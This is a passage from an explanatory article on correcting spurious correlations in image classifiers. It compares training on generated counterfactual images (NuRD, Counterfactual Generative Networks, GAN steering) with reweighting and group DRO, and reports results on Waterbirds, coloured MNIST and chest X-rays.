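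### Testing the idea with PixelCNN and VQ-VAE-2

Puli and colleagues turned their theory into a method called nuisance-randomised distillation, or NuRD. Its generative version follows the proposal described earlier and trains the classifier only on generated images. For each one, the program takes the label from one randomly chosen training image and the nuisance from another. NuRD also penalises the classifier for using features that reveal the nuisance, so its training maximises

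E[log p(y | r(x))] − λ · I([y, r(x)]; n).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the label and features together reveal about the nuisance. A separate network, the critic, estimates it by learning to distinguish real combinations of label, features and nuisance from ones in which the nuisance comes from another image. Puli and colleagues set λ to 1.

The method needs the nuisance only during training, and the nuisance can be more detailed than a label of land or water. For photographs of birds, it was the outer border of the picture, which was expected to show scenery and seldom the bird. For chest X-rays, it was the border outside the lungs. Almost every image then has its own nuisance value, so methods that rely on counting groups don't apply, but a generator can still take the border as an input.

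Cropping off the border would not have been enough, because scenery and scanner type also affect the middle of the picture. When Puli and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on cropped images, the classifiers scored 65% on birds and 39% on X-rays, about the same as with whole images.

Three image experiments are the most direct tests of PixelCNN and VQ-VAE-2 as debiasing tools. In each one, 90% of the training images followed the spurious correlation and 90% of the test images went against it. Random guessing would score about 50%.

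| Task | Generator | Training images | Ordinary training | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits, 0 or 1 | PixelCNN | 4,851 | 10% | 68% |
| chest X-rays, pneumonia or healthy | VQ-VAE-2 | 12,446 | 37% | 41% |
| Waterbirds | VQ-VAE-2 | 3,510 | 66% | about chance |

The result with coloured digits strongly supports the idea. Red went with one label and green with the other, and the ordinary classifier learned only the colour. Puli and colleagues had also made the digits themselves unreliable, so a classifier using only shape could score at most 75%. The classifier trained on PixelCNN's images scored 68%, closing nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the ordinary classifier's 10% and that maximum. The task was easy for the generator because each colour channel of each pixel could only be on or off. Some of the improvement may also have come from the penalty used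 in training the classifier, rather than from the images.

The same classifier scored 80% on held-out generated digits, above the 75% maximum possible on real digits with random colours. The generated digits must have carried some clue to the label that the real ones lack.

The gap was much larger on the X-rays, where the classifier scored 90% on generated images and 41% on real test images. The spurious correlation came from mixing two hospital collections, with 90% of the pneumonia images from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy images from CheXpert. Puli and colleagues suggest that the generated images may have varied too little with the requested nuisance, or may have been too low in quality.

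Their design makes a weak response plausible. Both of VQ-VAE-2's priors received the label, but only the decoder received the border. The codes for a pneumonia patient's lungs therefore followed the pattern of the real pneumonia images, nine in ten of which came from MIMIC. Any mark that MIMIC's scanners leave on the lung area would have stayed correlated with the pneumonia label, whatever border the decoder received. A classifier that used only such a mark would score about 90% on generated images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier scored only 70% on held-out real images that had the original correlation. Feeding the border to both priors would have stopped any such mark from tracking the label, but the images were only 32 pixels wide and may still have been too crude.

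On Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues tried several sizes of VQ-VAE-2, but none produced images from which a classifier could learn to recognise real birds. They suggest that the training set may have been too small. A classifier trained on balanced real photographs reached 90%, so the task was feasible. The paper's alternative method, which gives the real images different weights, worked better than generation in all three experiments.

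PixelCNN's success with digits supports the principle, but VQ-VAE-2's failures leave it unclear whether the principle works in practice when the generator is trained only on a small, biased dataset. The better-known successes come from generators with more built-in structure.

### Counterfactual Generative Networks

Sauer and Geiger's Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN) uses separate networks to generate an object's shape, its texture and the background. Normally, a generator prompted for an ostrich produces a feathered ostrich on a savannah. With a CGN, an engineer can instead combine the shape of an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry and the background of a diving scene.

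To make an image, the program goes through these steps:

1. It chooses a label and a random noise vector for each of the three networks.
2. The shape network produces a mask m, with values near 1 where the object is and near 0 elsewhere.
3. The texture network fills a whole picture f with the chosen surface.
4. The background network produces a scene b without an object in it.
5. A fixed formula combines them: x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b.

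The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where m is 1, the picture shows the texture; where m is 0, it shows the background; and where m is 0.5, it shows an even mixture. The formula has no trainable parameters, so training can't bypass the separation of object and background. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the three labels allow a billion combinations.

The CGN still has to learn which part of an ostrich picture is the ostrich, although the training images come only with class labels. On ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger used two existing models for this. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which means it was trained against a second network that learned to tell its images from real ones. U2-Net, trained on 10,553 images with marked objects, finds the most prominent object in a picture without being given the object's class.

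All three networks start as copies of BigGAN. During training they receive the same label and noise, as does an unaltered BigGAN, and four kinds of loss shape the result:

- The reconstruction loss compares the combined picture with the one from the unaltered BigGAN, both pixel by pixel and through the responses of a pretrained classifier. It keeps the result realistic.
- The shape loss adds up −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) over the pixels, which is 1 for m = 0.5 and 0 for m = 0 or 1. This pushes the mask towards a clean outline. A further term keeps the object between 10% and 90% of the image, since a mask that covers everything or nothing would defeat the purpose. A U2-Net at the end of the shape network supplies the first rough mask.
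- For the texture loss, the program cuts 36 small patches from the area where the mask is strongest, arranges them in a 6 × 6 grid and pulls the texture network's output towards that grid. The patches keep local detail such as an eye but lose the animal's outline.
- The background loss is the prominence that U2-Net finds in the background picture. As training lowers it, the object shrinks and finally disappears, and the network fills the space with scenery.

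Sauer and Geiger tested the losses by removing them one at a time. They scored the pictures with the Inception score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to classify. BigGAN scored 202.9 and the full CGN 130.2. Without the texture loss the score rose to 198.4, but only because the mask spread over almost the whole image and the texture network kept producing ordinary BigGAN pictures. Removing the background loss had a similar effect on the background network. The CGN therefore gains control but produces less realistic images. Training the ImageNet version took only 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card, because it builds on BigGAN, which was already trained.

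The version for handwritten digits is simpler and uses no pretrained models. A second texture network replaces the background network, since digits don't need a coherent scene behind them. Near the end of each texture network, a layer cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys any outline of a digit.

### Results on digits

Sauer and Geiger trained classifiers on coloured MNIST and on two harder versions of it. In double-coloured MNIST, the digit and the background each have a colour tied to the class. In Wildlife MNIST, each class has its own striped texture on the digit and its own veined texture behind it. In the test images, only the shape of the digit indicates the class.

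The experiments compared the counterfactual generative network (CGN) with ordinary GAN samples and with two methods that use no generated images. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a rule that works equally well in several training sets with different bias levels. Learning Not to Learn (LNTL) penalises features from which another network can predict the colour.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | Double-coloured MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
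|---|---|---|---|
| real images only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| real and ordinary GAN images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| real and CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| IRM, two training sets | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five training sets | not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| LNTL | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |

The most informative comparison is with the ordinary GAN, which also gave the classifier extra images. Its digits had the same colours as the real ones, and accuracy barely changed. The gain from the CGN must come from the new combinations, not from the extra data. Training on CGN images lowered accuracy only slightly on images with the original correlation, from 100% to 97.4% on double-coloured MNIST and to 99.2% on Wildlife MNIST.

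The real digits stayed in the training set, so the correlation never disappeared. Weakening it was enough, because a rule based on shape fits every image, while a rule based on colour fits the real images and only about one in ten of the counterfactual ones. Suppose colour always matches class in the 50,000 real images. With 10,000 counterfactual images added, the colour rule is still right on 85% of all images, and with 50,000 added it is right on 55%. This fits Sauer and Geiger's observation that fewer than 10,000 counterfactual images made little difference and that accuracy kept rising as they added more.

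They also found that drawing the same digit in several colours worked better than drawing a new digit each time. Their explanation is that repeating a shape gives the classifier a steadier signal about what stays the same. If so, counterfactual images have an advantage over sampled images that the formula for the nuisance-randomised distribution doesn't capture, since it describes only how often each kind of image appears.

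In the main experiments Sauer and Geiger told the classifier that shape was the feature to learn, but they also showed how to identify that feature from data. They trained three classifiers on CGN images, one each for shape, digit colour and background colour, and tested them on double-coloured digits with correlations of 90%, 95% and 100%. The shape classifier scored about 85% every time, while the digit-colour classifier rose from 58.7% to 65.1% and the background-colour classifier from 82.5% to 90.2%, so only shape had a stable relation to the label. This procedure needs several datasets with different bias levels, which an engineer with one biased collection doesn't have.

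### Results on ImageNet

For photographs, Sauer and Geiger trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on equal numbers of real and CGN images. They gave it three output layers, or heads: one learned to predict the label of the shape, one the label of the texture and one the label of the background. The classifier averages the three heads' predictions to get its final answer.

One test uses pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shape bias, which is the share of decisions that follow the shape, was 21.39% for a network trained on ImageNet alone and 54.82% for the shape head of the new network. It was 16.67% for the texture head, so an engineer can steer a classifier towards either shape or texture.

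Ordinary ImageNet accuracy, however, fell from 76.13% to 73.98%. An older technique repaints the training photographs in the style of various artworks. Training only on the repainted images raised the shape bias to 81.37% but lowered accuracy to 60.18%, while mixing them with real photographs gave a shape bias of 34.65% and an accuracy of 74.59%. The CGN's 54.82% shape bias is for the shape head alone and its 73.98% accuracy is for the average of the three heads, so its apparent advantage over the older technique comes from combining figures for two different outputs.

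Another test measures how much a classifier relies on backgrounds. It places objects from nine broad classes on a background from the same class or on a random one. The difference in accuracy between the two cases is called the background gap.

| Trained on | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |
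| random-background photographs only | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 points |

The gap shrank by 4.0 points, but only 1.2 of those came from better recognition on random backgrounds, and the other 2.8 came from worse recognition on familiar ones. Sauer and Geiger attribute the remaining 3.3 points partly to the difference between generated and real images. Training directly on cut-out objects with random backgrounds nearly closed the gap but greatly lowered accuracy everywhere, which they attribute to the smaller dataset. A generator should avoid that problem because it can produce any number of images.

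The gains on photographs are far smaller than on digits. ImageNet's correlations are weaker than those in the digit sets, so there was less to correct. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that their method assumes one main object and a clear division between object and background, which many medical images lack.

### Steering, editing and worst-case variation

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) varies the nuisance without building a new generator. It uses the finding that certain directions in a GAN's internal representation correspond to changes of viewpoint, background or scene. A step in one of these directions has a similar effect on a picture of a dog and a picture of a teapot. The program can therefore set the size and direction of the step without regard to the class, which makes those aspects of the picture independent of the label.

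They added altered images from BigGAN to the real photographs. Like Sauer and Geiger, they point out that plain GAN samples reproduce the correlations of the training set, so the steering is essential.

Mao and colleagues also used the directions to measure how biased ImageNet is. They generated images using known steps along the directions, trained a network to recover the steps from the images, and applied it to real photographs. A simple classifier could then predict the class from the recovered viewpoint and background alone, up to eight times better than chance. This probably underestimates the bias, because a GAN captures only some of the nuisances. The correlation between nuisances and class was much weaker in their altered images than in the original data, and weaker than in the output of four other augmentation methods.

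The network ResNet-152 reached 39.3% accuracy on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions and places. It beat the published benchmark by more than nine points and maintained its accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs, the method beat established ones by up to 12%.

Mao and colleagues support their choice of steps with a theorem. Let P(y | do(x)) be the true causal effect of the image on the label, free of any common cause. For an intervention z on the nuisance, this effect lies between P(y, x | z) and P(y, x | z) + 1 − P(x | z). The width of this interval is 1 − P(x | z), so the best interventions make the image most probable. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem, which guarantees little about any one intervention. The probability of a particular photograph is close to zero, so the interval covers almost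 everything from 0 to 1.

In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) relied on people to mark the region of an image that justifies its label, for instance with a box around the bird. The program then makes two kinds of altered image. It changes the area outside the box and keeps the label, which teaches the classifier that the background is irrelevant. It also replaces the contents of the box and marks the label as no longer applying. A landscape without its bird becomes an example of "not a waterbird", so training penalises a classifier that still predicts "waterbird" because of the lake. Chang and colleagues found that this improved accuracy over competing methods when the spurious correlation broke, and that the classifiers focused more on the marked regions.

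This method keeps the bird's real pixels, so a poor generator can damage only the background. But a box doesn't follow the bird's outline, so some of the original background usually remains inside it.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, dealt with conditions such as snow, darkness or poor contrast. They first train a model of natural variation G(x, δ), which takes a real image x and a setting δ and returns the same scene under a different condition. They learn it from two unmatched collections, such as road signs in daylight and other road signs at night. The classifier f then trains on the most damaging setting for each image:

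min over f of E[ max over δ of loss(f(G(x, δ)), y) ].

One version searches for that setting by following the gradient of the loss. A simpler one draws several settings at random and keeps the one with the highest loss. Robey and colleagues reported that classifiers trained this way were more accurate under natural changes in conditions than classifiers trained ordinarily or against tiny artificial disturbances.

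Training on the worst setting is stricter than randomising. If a classifier relies on brightness, random settings will often leave its answer unchanged, while the worst setting exposes the weakness every time. This can backfire if G makes mistakes. If a setting turns a sign into an unreadable smear, the search will tend to choose it, and the classifier will train on an image with no right answer.

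### The outside knowledge in each method

A single biased dataset can't show which of two correlated features is the spurious one. Each of these methods therefore gets information from somewhere else:

| Method | What people supply | What other models or data supply |
|---|---|---|
| NuRD (Puli and colleagues) | a recorded nuisance for every training image | nothing for the generator |
| CGN on digits (Sauer and Geiger) | the division into shape and textures, and the choice of shape as the right feature | nothing |
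| CGN on ImageNet (Sauer and Geiger) | the division into shape, texture and background | BigGAN, U2-Net and a pretrained classifier for comparing images |
| Generative interventions (Mao and colleagues) | the choice of steps that leave the object intact | BigGAN |
| Altered regions (Chang and colleagues) | marks around the relevant part of each image | a method of filling in the altered region |
| Natural variation (Robey and colleagues) | the kind of variation to guard against | images that show that variation |

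BigGAN adds less new information than it may seem to, because its developers trained it on ImageNet, the same dataset whose correlations the CGN and the generative interventions are meant to break. The two methods add a separation of object from scene, which the CGN gets from the objects U2-Net marks and the generative interventions get from the choice of steering directions.

Supporters can reasonably see this dependence as a strength. People often know that a cow on a beach is still a cow, and a generator turns that knowledge into training images that any classifier can use. Of these methods, NuRD with PixelCNN and VQ-VAE-2 gives its generator the least information. Each image comes with a recorded nuisance but no rule about which pixels belong to the object, so the generator has to learn from the examples how a bird differs from its background.

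## The case against: a generator can only return what its training data held

Sceptics object that a generator trained only on biased photographs can't teach a classifier anything that isn't in those photographs. Information theory makes this objection precise.

### The data-processing inequality

Let W stand for the facts a classifier needs, such as what distinguishes a waterbird from a landbird. Let D be the real training set, and let Z be anything computed from it, such as a set of generated images or a classifier trained on them. Then

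I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D).

I denotes mutual information, as in NuRD's training objective. Processing the real set can preserve or destroy information about birds, but it can't create any.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to synthetic training data, mainly for language models. It rests on the assumption that p(Z | W, D) = p(Z | D), which means that the facts W influence Z only through the real set. The proof splits the information in D and Z together in two ways:

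I(W; D, Z) = I(W; D) + I(W; Z | D) = I(W; Z) + I(W; D | Z).

Under the assumption, I(W; Z | D) is zero, so I(W; Z) equals I(W; D) minus a quantity that is never negative.

The generator's random noise makes the images differ from one another, but it adds no information about W because it is unrelated to W. Keeping the real photographs alongside the generated ones doesn't raise the limit either, because the combined set is still computed from D.

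*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample can determine an unknown quantity. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the share of waterbirds on land that face left, and half of the 56 in Waterbirds do. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points. Adding the 1,001 generated images needed to balance the group would appear to reduce it to 1.5 points. But if the generator learned which way these birds face from the same 56 photographs, the actual standard error is still at least 6.7 points.

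*Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) treats the accuracy of a classifier trained on real data as an upper limit for one trained on synthetic data from the same source. This is a stronger claim than the inequality, which limits information rather than accuracy. The accuracy limit no longer applies if the generator first trained on other data.

### Generative training does not itself separate cause from correlate

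A model that has to reproduce the whole picture may not learn the bird and the background as separate things. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) tested whether 4,260 models could separate properties that went together. The models were six kinds of VAE designed to give each property of a scene its own latent variable, trained on simple scenes in which two properties were correlated, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on one strongly correlated dataset, even the one that separated properties best mixed size and angle in two of its latents.

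These VAEs draw their latents independently, so if one latent held the type of bird and another the background, the model would produce waterbirds on land as often as waterbirds on water. At a bias level of 0.95, with both labels equally common, this mismatch would lower the log-likelihood by about 0.71 bits per image. A model can avoid this drop by mixing the two properties in its latents, and Träuble and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that matches correlated data perfectly must mix them.

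A small number of labels could undo the mixing after training, and training on pairs of images that differ in only some properties could reduce it. The models could also generate combinations of properties outside the training data, which supports the case for using generated images. A PixelCNN that receives the label and nuisance as inputs avoids that penalty because it doesn't have to predict how often they occur together. But it can still link the label to properties that nobody recorded.

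Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, tested whether generative models also learn shortcuts, meaning simple spurious features that are enough to predict the training labels. They trained VAEs together with a classifier that reads the latent. On coloured MNIST, these did no better than an ordinary network once the link between colour and label had changed:

| Classifier | Accuracy after the link changed |
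|---|---|
| ordinary network | 17.8% |
| two VAE classifiers with an undivided latent | 13.2% and 11.4% |
| Chroma-VAE, using the second part of its latent | 72.4% |

Having to reconstruct the digit kept its shape in the latent, but didn't stop the classifier from using its colour.

Yang and colleagues also found that shortcuts take up little of the latent space. A colour needs only a few numbers, while the shape of a handwritten digit needs many. Chroma-VAE uses this difference to isolate the shortcut:

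1. It divides the latent into a small part z₁ and a larger part z₂.
2. The decoder rebuilds the image from both parts, but the classifier sees only z₁. Training therefore rewards z₁ for holding whatever predicts the label most cheaply, which is usually the shortcut.
3. The rest of the image has to go into z₂, and the KL penalty discourages repeating the colour there.
4. A second classifier learns to predict the label from z₂ alone, and this is the one that the engineer uses.

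The method doesn't need the nuisance to be recorded. Yang and colleagues also applied it to data in which the shortcut predicted every training label, so there were no images where the shortcut gave the wrong label. The method instead assumes that the spurious feature is simpler than the right one. If the right feature were simpler, z₁ would encode it and the second classifier would have to use something worse. Yang and colleagues name the backgrounds in Waterbirds as a difficulty, probably because a few numbers can't encode a forest or lake. The method also depends on the quality of the VAE.

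Later work is more favourable to generative models. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, train a model of p(x | y) and classify an image with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(y) p(x | y).

A model of p(x | y), unlike an ordinary network, has to account for every part of the picture, including the bill and feet. Suppose a picture shows a waterbird on land, where the background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1 and the bird's shape favours "waterbird" by 1,000 to 1. If the two clues are independent within each type of bird, together they favour "waterbird" by about 53 to 1. Li, Kumar and Pathak report that diffusion and autoregressive classifiers of this kind did best on five image and text benchmarks where the test data differed from the training data.

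Generative training therefore doesn't always lead to shortcuts, though the VAE results show it doesn't reliably prevent them. In both papers the generative model is part of the classifier, so neither tests a separate classifier trained on generated images.

### A generator sampled as trained passes the correlation on

If an engineer requests only a label, even a perfect generator produces

p(x | y) = Σₙ p(n | y) p(x | y, n).

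The factor p(n | y) is the training set's correlation between the label y and the spurious feature n. At a bias level of 0.95, one in twenty generated waterbirds would appear on land, as in the real photographs.

Real generators can be more or less biased than their training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained diffusion models on coloured digits and on faces in which age correlated with sex, then varied only the sampling settings. Strong guidance, which pushes an image further towards the requested label, raised the bias above the training level, perhaps because it favours typical members of a class. Weak guidance and fewer denoising steps could lower the bias but never removed it. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a lawyer, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. They also cite an earlier experiment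 in which human annotators found that a diffusion model trained on Waterbirds had amplified the bias.

*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) uses the bias a generator inherits from its training data. It samples images from a diffusion model conditioned on the label and trains a deliberately biased classifier on them. That classifier's responses to the real photographs then guide the training of a second, debiased classifier. A classifier trained on the real photographs would be less useful as the biased one, because it could memorise the exceptions to the bias.

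The bias may also build up if generated images enter one training set after another. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) simulated this with Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in 15 classes whose objects are strongly linked to their backgrounds. Performance tended to fall over successive generations, though a general loss of image quality could also contribute to this.

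Sauer and Geiger's ordinary GAN samples fit the same pattern, since they hardly improved accuracy on coloured digits. But in the debiasing proposal, the engineer chooses the nuisance feature as well as the label. The objection then applies only to the extent that the generator fails to produce the requested nuisance feature or links an unrecorded feature to the label, as may have happened with Puli and colleagues' X-rays.

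### Information in the data and information a network can use

The inequality compares what an ideal learner could infer from each dataset. Ordinary training is far from ideal, so a dataset with less information can produce a better classifier. For example, an engineer might discard most of the landbirds on land until the groups are equal. This can only lose information about birds, but it stops the background from predicting the label. The lack of new information in generated images therefore doesn't rule out a better classifier.

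Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a related result for processing a classifier's inputs. They study a classifier that estimates the average of each of two classes from N examples per class and assigns a new case to the nearer average. If each case consists of d measurements and S expresses how well separated the classes are, the error rate is approximately

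Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²))),

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With S = 4, N = 50 and d = 1,000, the error is about 14%. Reducing the measurements to 100 while preserving the separation lowers it to about 4%, although the best possible classifier makes 2.3% errors either way. Turgeman and Tirer prove that such an improvement exists for any finite number of training examples. Their procedure learns which measurements to combine from additional unlabelled examples, however, so part of the gain comes from more data.

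In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object to the standard measure of information because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone to play board games better than any human. By the standard measure, its training added almost no information beyond the rules. They propose measuring the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, an amount that computation can increase. They add that more structure doesn't guarantee better results on any particular new task.

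The engineer can also add information from outside the photographs. If S now stands for this outside information, the limit becomes

I(W; D, S) = I(W; D) + I(W; S | D).

Li, Sun and Deng derive this for signals such as an automatic check on whether an answer is correct. In debiasing, S includes the recorded nuisance and the decision that it should not affect the label. It also includes structure built into the generator, such as the CGN's separate networks for shape, texture and background.

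How much the outside information matters depends on the dataset. If the bird's shape always determines the label and the bias level is 0.95, the exceptions show that shape is the better rule, but it is difficult to get a network to learn it. At a bias level of 1, both rules fit every photograph, so somebody has to specify which one to use. In Puli and colleagues' coloured digits, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so more data of the same kind would not have led ordinary training to prefer shape. The classifier trained on PixelCNN's images far outscored the one trained on real images, exceeding the supposed upper limit on accuracy, but it also benefited from the recorded colours.

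Sceptics can still reply that reweighting real photographs can make use of the same recorded nuisance variable without adding generator errors.

### Generated images under adversarial attack

Work on a different problem, adversarial attacks, provides evidence that generated images can help without outside data. An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for people to notice but causes a classifier to give the wrong answer. The usual defence is to train on attacked images, which requires far more data than ordinary training.

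Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, worked with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained a generator and an ordinary classifier on these photographs, sampled a million images, and used the classifier to label most of them. They then trained a second classifier to resist attacks, using both real and generated images. Its accuracy under attack depended on the generator:

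| Source of the added images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| none | 54.44% |
| a bell-curve (Gaussian) model for each class | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a deep VAE | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, another GAN | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 60.73% |

Even the extremely blurry Gaussian images helped slightly. With a larger network and 100 million diffusion images, accuracy reached 66.10%. The previous best was 57.14% without outside data and 65.87% with additional real photographs. Training on a million diffusion images alone gave 58.43%, compared with 54.44% for the real training set alone and only 43.34% for BigGAN's images alone.

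These gains would be weak evidence here if the generators had trained on additional photographs. Gowal and colleagues state that all the CIFAR-10 generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. *Doing More with Less* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they confirmed this with the developers of the two models they downloaded, VDVAE and the diffusion model. The classifier that supplied the labels had also trained only on CIFAR-10. The exception in the wider study is TinyImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, where the generator had trained on all of ImageNet. The improvement there, from 21.56% to 26.66%, may be partly due to the additional photographs.

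The CIFAR-10 result doesn't violate the inequality, because a network can overfit 50,000 photographs more easily than a million varied samples. The diffusion samples also weren't simply copies of the training photographs. Gowal and colleagues found that a sample's nearest neighbour was a training photograph 29.29% of the time and an unseen test photograph 29.17% of the time.

CIFAR-10's test photographs come from the same distribution as its training photographs, so more samples from that distribution are useful. Debiasing instead needs a different mixture of birds and backgrounds. Gowal and colleagues' conditions for success are also harder to meet here. The labelling classifier must be accurate, but one trained on biased photographs would tend to label a waterbird on land as a landbird. Asking the generator for an image of a chosen class avoids that step, provided that it draws the right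 bird. The generator must also be able to produce every kind of realistic image, including rare combinations of bird and background.

The result does suggest one way generated images could help with a spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues' networks had in effect memorised the rare birds, and a network can't memorise exceptions if it keeps receiving new ones. But the new exceptions would have to be correct, and the generator can learn them only from the same few rare photographs.

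## The case for rebalancing real images instead

To train a generator that draws a chosen bird on a chosen background, an engineer needs to know the label and the nuisance of every training image, which is also enough to rebalance the real photographs directly. Rebalancing avoids two faults of generated images. A generated image of a waterbird on land may have blur that reveals it is generated, or it may show water instead of land. In NuRD's image experiments, reweighting real images worked better than generating new ones.

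### Weighting each photograph

The training images follow p(y, n) p(x | y, n), and the nuisance-randomised distribution is p(y) p(n) p(x | y, n). To make the first behave like the second, the engineer multiplies the loss on each image by the ratio of the two:

w = p(y) p(n) / p(y, n).

The factor p(x | y, n), which a generator has to learn, cancels, so the weight doesn't depend on it. With only a few groups, counting the images in each is enough to estimate the weight. *Predictive Modeling in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), another version of the NuRD paper, writes the same weight as p(y) / p(y | n). When the nuisance is too detailed to count, such as the border of an X-ray, the paper trains a model to estimate p(y | n).

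For 1,000 birds at a bias level of 0.95, each label and each background makes up half the set, so p(y) p(n) is 0.25 for every group. The weights are then 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and 0.25/0.025, or 10:

| Group | Images | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | 475 | 0.53 | 250 |
| waterbird on land | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| landbird on water | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| landbird on land | 475 | 0.53 | 250 |

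The background no longer predicts the label, but half of the total weight now rests on 50 photographs. The effective sample size expresses the cost:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.277 + 50 × 100) ≈ 190.

An average over the 1,000 weighted images is about as noisy as a plain average over 190 images spread evenly across the groups. When both labels are equally common and equally biased, the formula for this equivalent number simplifies to 4Nb(1 − b), where N is the number of images and b is the bias level. For 1,000 images, it gives 78 at a bias level of 0.98 and zero at 1.

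The method fails when there are no waterbirds on land, because p(y, n) is then zero, the weight is undefined, and there is no photograph to apply it to. Different weights wouldn't help, because the background is independent of the label only if the share of waterbirds on land equals the share of waterbirds times the share of land backgrounds. If the first share is zero, one of the other two must be zero as well, so the engineer would have to drop every photograph of a waterbird or every photograph with a land background.

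### Why the weights can lose their effect

A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, so the loss on each image falls close to zero and stays close to zero even when multiplied by ten. Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that weighting the loss made a clear difference early in training, but after enough passes through the data the networks behaved like unweighted ones, for most weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A 2025 replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, also found that the effect fades.

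Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, use margin theory to explain this. Once a network separates the classes, further training mainly moves the boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap between them. That position depends on the images nearest the boundary, not on how heavily each image is weighted.

The fitted network can still use the background to classify 950 birds and memorise the other 50. Weighting doesn't prevent this, since there are still only 50 birds to memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that discarding images from the common groups worked in very large networks where extra weight on the rare groups failed. When discarding leaves 25 birds in each group, the background gives the right answer for only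 50 of 100, so using it no longer reduces the amount the network has to memorise.

Discarding images shrinks the sample to 100, compared with an effective sample size of 190 under weighting, but a small balanced sample can be enough. A balanced subset of Waterbirds can hold only 224 of the 4,795 training photographs. In the comparison that Kirichenko and colleagues report, training on such a subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, while ordinary training on all the photographs gave 74.9%. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they didn't have to learn general visual features from 224 photographs.

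### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them as training proceeds, so that the network always works hardest on the group where it is doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues define the aim as

min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g),

where θ stands for the network's settings. Their algorithm works as follows:

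1. Give each group an equal weight q, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, pick an image from it, and compute the loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that image, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Return to step 2.

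Suppose η is 0.1 and the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and at 0.1 for each of the other three groups. After ten updates per group, the weight of waterbirds on land rises from 0.25 to 0.69. As the network improves on them, their weight grows more slowly and the other groups' weights can catch up.

Fixed weights can't always achieve the same result. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't. In their counterexample with two data points, one parameter setting keeps the loss on both points at or below 0.6. But for any fixed weights, the setting with the lowest weighted loss fits one point and leaves a loss of 1.0 on the other.

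Group DRO has the same weakness as weighting if the network fits everything, because the worst group's training loss is then also near zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made the L2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. The worst-group accuracies on test images were:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, standard penalty | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| group DRO, standard penalty | 76.9% | 41.1% |
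| ordinary, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| group DRO, strong penalty and size adjustment | 90.5% | 87.8% |

Under the strong penalty, no network could fit every training image. With ordinary training, the errors fell in the rare groups, and the network correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

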